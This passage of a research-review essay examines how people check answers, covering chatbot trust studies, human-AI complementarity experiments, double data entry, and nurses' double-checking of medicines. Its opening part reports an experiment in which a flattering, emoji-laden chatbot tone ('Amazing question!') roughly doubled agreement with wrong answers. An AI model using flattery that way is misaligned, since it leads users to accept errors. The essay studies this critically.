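Trust in chatbots, familiarity with the topic and doubts about the chatbot's ability mostly affected how readily people accepted any answer, right or wrong. People who knew more about chatbots and related technology did better when the chatbot was wrong, and not clearly worse when it was right. The same was true of people who were more confident in their own answers. A participant whose knowledge was one standard deviation above average had about 50% higher odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong. This is a correlation, however, and the researchers measured knowledge and trust after the questions, so answering them may have influenced the scores.

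Yazan and colleagues tested tone by giving half the participants a chatbot that presented the same information with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" This roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. The paper focuses on that result, but the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057). A warm tone therefore seems to make people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Participants' accuracy on questions the chatbot got wrong didn't clearly fall, perhaps because many of those who disagreed with it also chose a wrong option.

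Using other AI tools made people slightly more accurate, but opening more ordinary websites didn't. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which sources conflict, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading one in the search results, so someone who checked could easily find the same error. Searching might have helped more with questions whose answers are easy to look up.

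The experiment probably underestimates how many people never check, because the researchers excluded anyone who copied the chatbot's answers to all six questions and finished in under five minutes. Every question also had a search button beside it, which is a stronger reminder to check than most chatbots give.

### Two candidate answers or a problem in parts

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried to help people answer questions on which GPT-5 mini, a small model, had low confidence. The questions covered science, logic, long texts and deceptive behaviour by AI systems, so only some involved calculation. One group saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Another saw each question split into parts and had to answer the parts on which the model's confidence was below 80%. A comparison group got neither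 kind of help. Everyone could search the web.

The table shows the share of final answers that were right on 122 questions. The model's own answer was right on 46 and wrong on 76.

| | Model right | Model wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Two candidate answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Problem in parts | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Seeing two candidates raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was only 5.3 points, which is not statistically significant. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that people relied too much on the suggestions. However, the published margins of error imply that the 12-point difference in accuracy gains could be due to chance.

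Splitting the problem avoided this imbalance only because it didn't detectably help in either case. Xu and colleagues write that both methods improved accuracy on the low-confidence questions, but by their counts of individual answers, accuracy was 26.3% with split problems, slightly below the 28.4% for people without help. The groups were also recruited separately, and only 46 and 59 people tried the two methods, compared with 420 who answered without help.

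Anyone who works out part of a problem recomputes that part, but people had to answer only about 20% of the parts, and the model then assembled the final answer. The method would have been close to independent recomputation of the whole problem if people had answered every part without seeing the model's work. The main text says participants didn't see the model's answers, but the appendix says the screen showed its answer to each part. If the appendix is right, people didn't independently recompute even the parts they worked out.

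How much people recomputed also varied widely. In questions that chained several facts together, they had to answer nearly half of the parts, and accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, counting the most common answer to each question. In questions about long stories, they had to answer only 0.5% of the parts, so human recomputation explains almost none of the improvement from 37.5% to 62.5%. In some logic puzzles, the model made each person's statement a separate part but left out the step of finding a solution that fitted them all. People couldn't correct that step because it never appeared on the screen.

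### Reading again or typing again

Data entry allows a cleaner comparison between rechecking work and redoing it. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to enter 30 data sheets in one of three ways. Some typed the data once. Others typed it once and then compared the screen with the paper (visual checking). The rest typed everything twice and resolved any differences between the two versions (double entry).

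Visual checking left about 31 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than typing the data once without checking. Because of these errors, two-thirds of the students who checked visually got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, which indicates how consistently a set of questions measures the same thing. Some values were off by more than 0.40 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

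Someone who compares 4,567 on paper with 4,576 on a screen has to notice the swapped digits. In double entry, a program compares two typed versions and finds every difference, so it misses an error only if both versions contain the same one. If a typist gets one digit in 100 wrong, at random, both versions will be wrong at the same digit once in 10,000 digits, and will show the same wrong digit only once in 90,000.

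Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, planted errors in data from 20 sheets and asked 412 students to find and correct them. Double entry was again much more accurate than visual checking, and it was also more accurate than reading the data aloud, alone or with a partner. It is substantially slower, which is why many researchers don't use it. Reading aloud alone was faster than double entry and often much more accurate than reading aloud with a partner, so having a second person didn't help.

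Double entry still left some errors, and in every case the student had made the two versions match each other instead of the original sheets. Sometimes this replaced a right value with a wrong one. Barchard and colleagues suggest having a new person resolve the differences by checking the original sheets. The same advice applies to anyone who recalculates a total and gets a different result, since it is tempting to adjust the second calculation until it agrees with the first.

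Doing the work twice doesn't help if both attempts start from the same wrong input, such as the treasurer's list.

### When a second person checks

People may check less when they share the job. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes experiments in which people monitored automated decisions in a chemical plant. Members of two-person teams checked fewer decisions than people working alone. In one experiment, a team's combined checks did not significantly exceed those of one person working alone. Two aviation studies found that pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals.

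Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. According to *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, an early comparison found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one. That is 29% fewer errors, but avoiding each error took about 1,160 double checks. If the second nurse spent one minute on each check, preventing one error would take about 19 hours of that nurse's time. The researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically.

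A later systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether two nurses make fewer errors than one. Most of the studies it covered didn't define or measure whether the two checks were independent, according to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites the same review as showing that double-checking is ineffective as nurses practise it. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a lack of good studies doesn't show that double-checking fails.

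Nurses seldom double-check independently, even when they carry out the checks the rules require. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, cites a study by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were independent. Checks in which one nurse had already told the other what to expect showed no significant benefit. A second nurse's signature therefore shows that a check took place, but not that anyone recalculated the dose.

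A double check can miss an error because the checkers skip the step containing it or because they don't recognise it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 medication errors that teams made before the double check, all of which still reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses discussed the step containing the error but didn't notice the mistake. In the other 15, they presumably never discussed that step. A checklist could help with steps that nurses skip, but they could still tick off a wrong dose that looks right to them. The result is worse than in the sepsis simulation that ISMP cites, but both suggest that having two people present is not enough.

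There is better evidence that checking independently helps. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes to find trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. This fits Panko's spreadsheet experiment, where groups did better only because they pooled what people had found alone. The rail study compared two kinds of pair with each other, so it doesn't show how much a second person adds.

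Participants in the rail experiment were also more accurate when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse and combine it. A nurse who compares a label with a prescription is matching information. Working out a dose from a child's weight is harder, and a nurse who has just heard a colleague's figure has less reason to do it.
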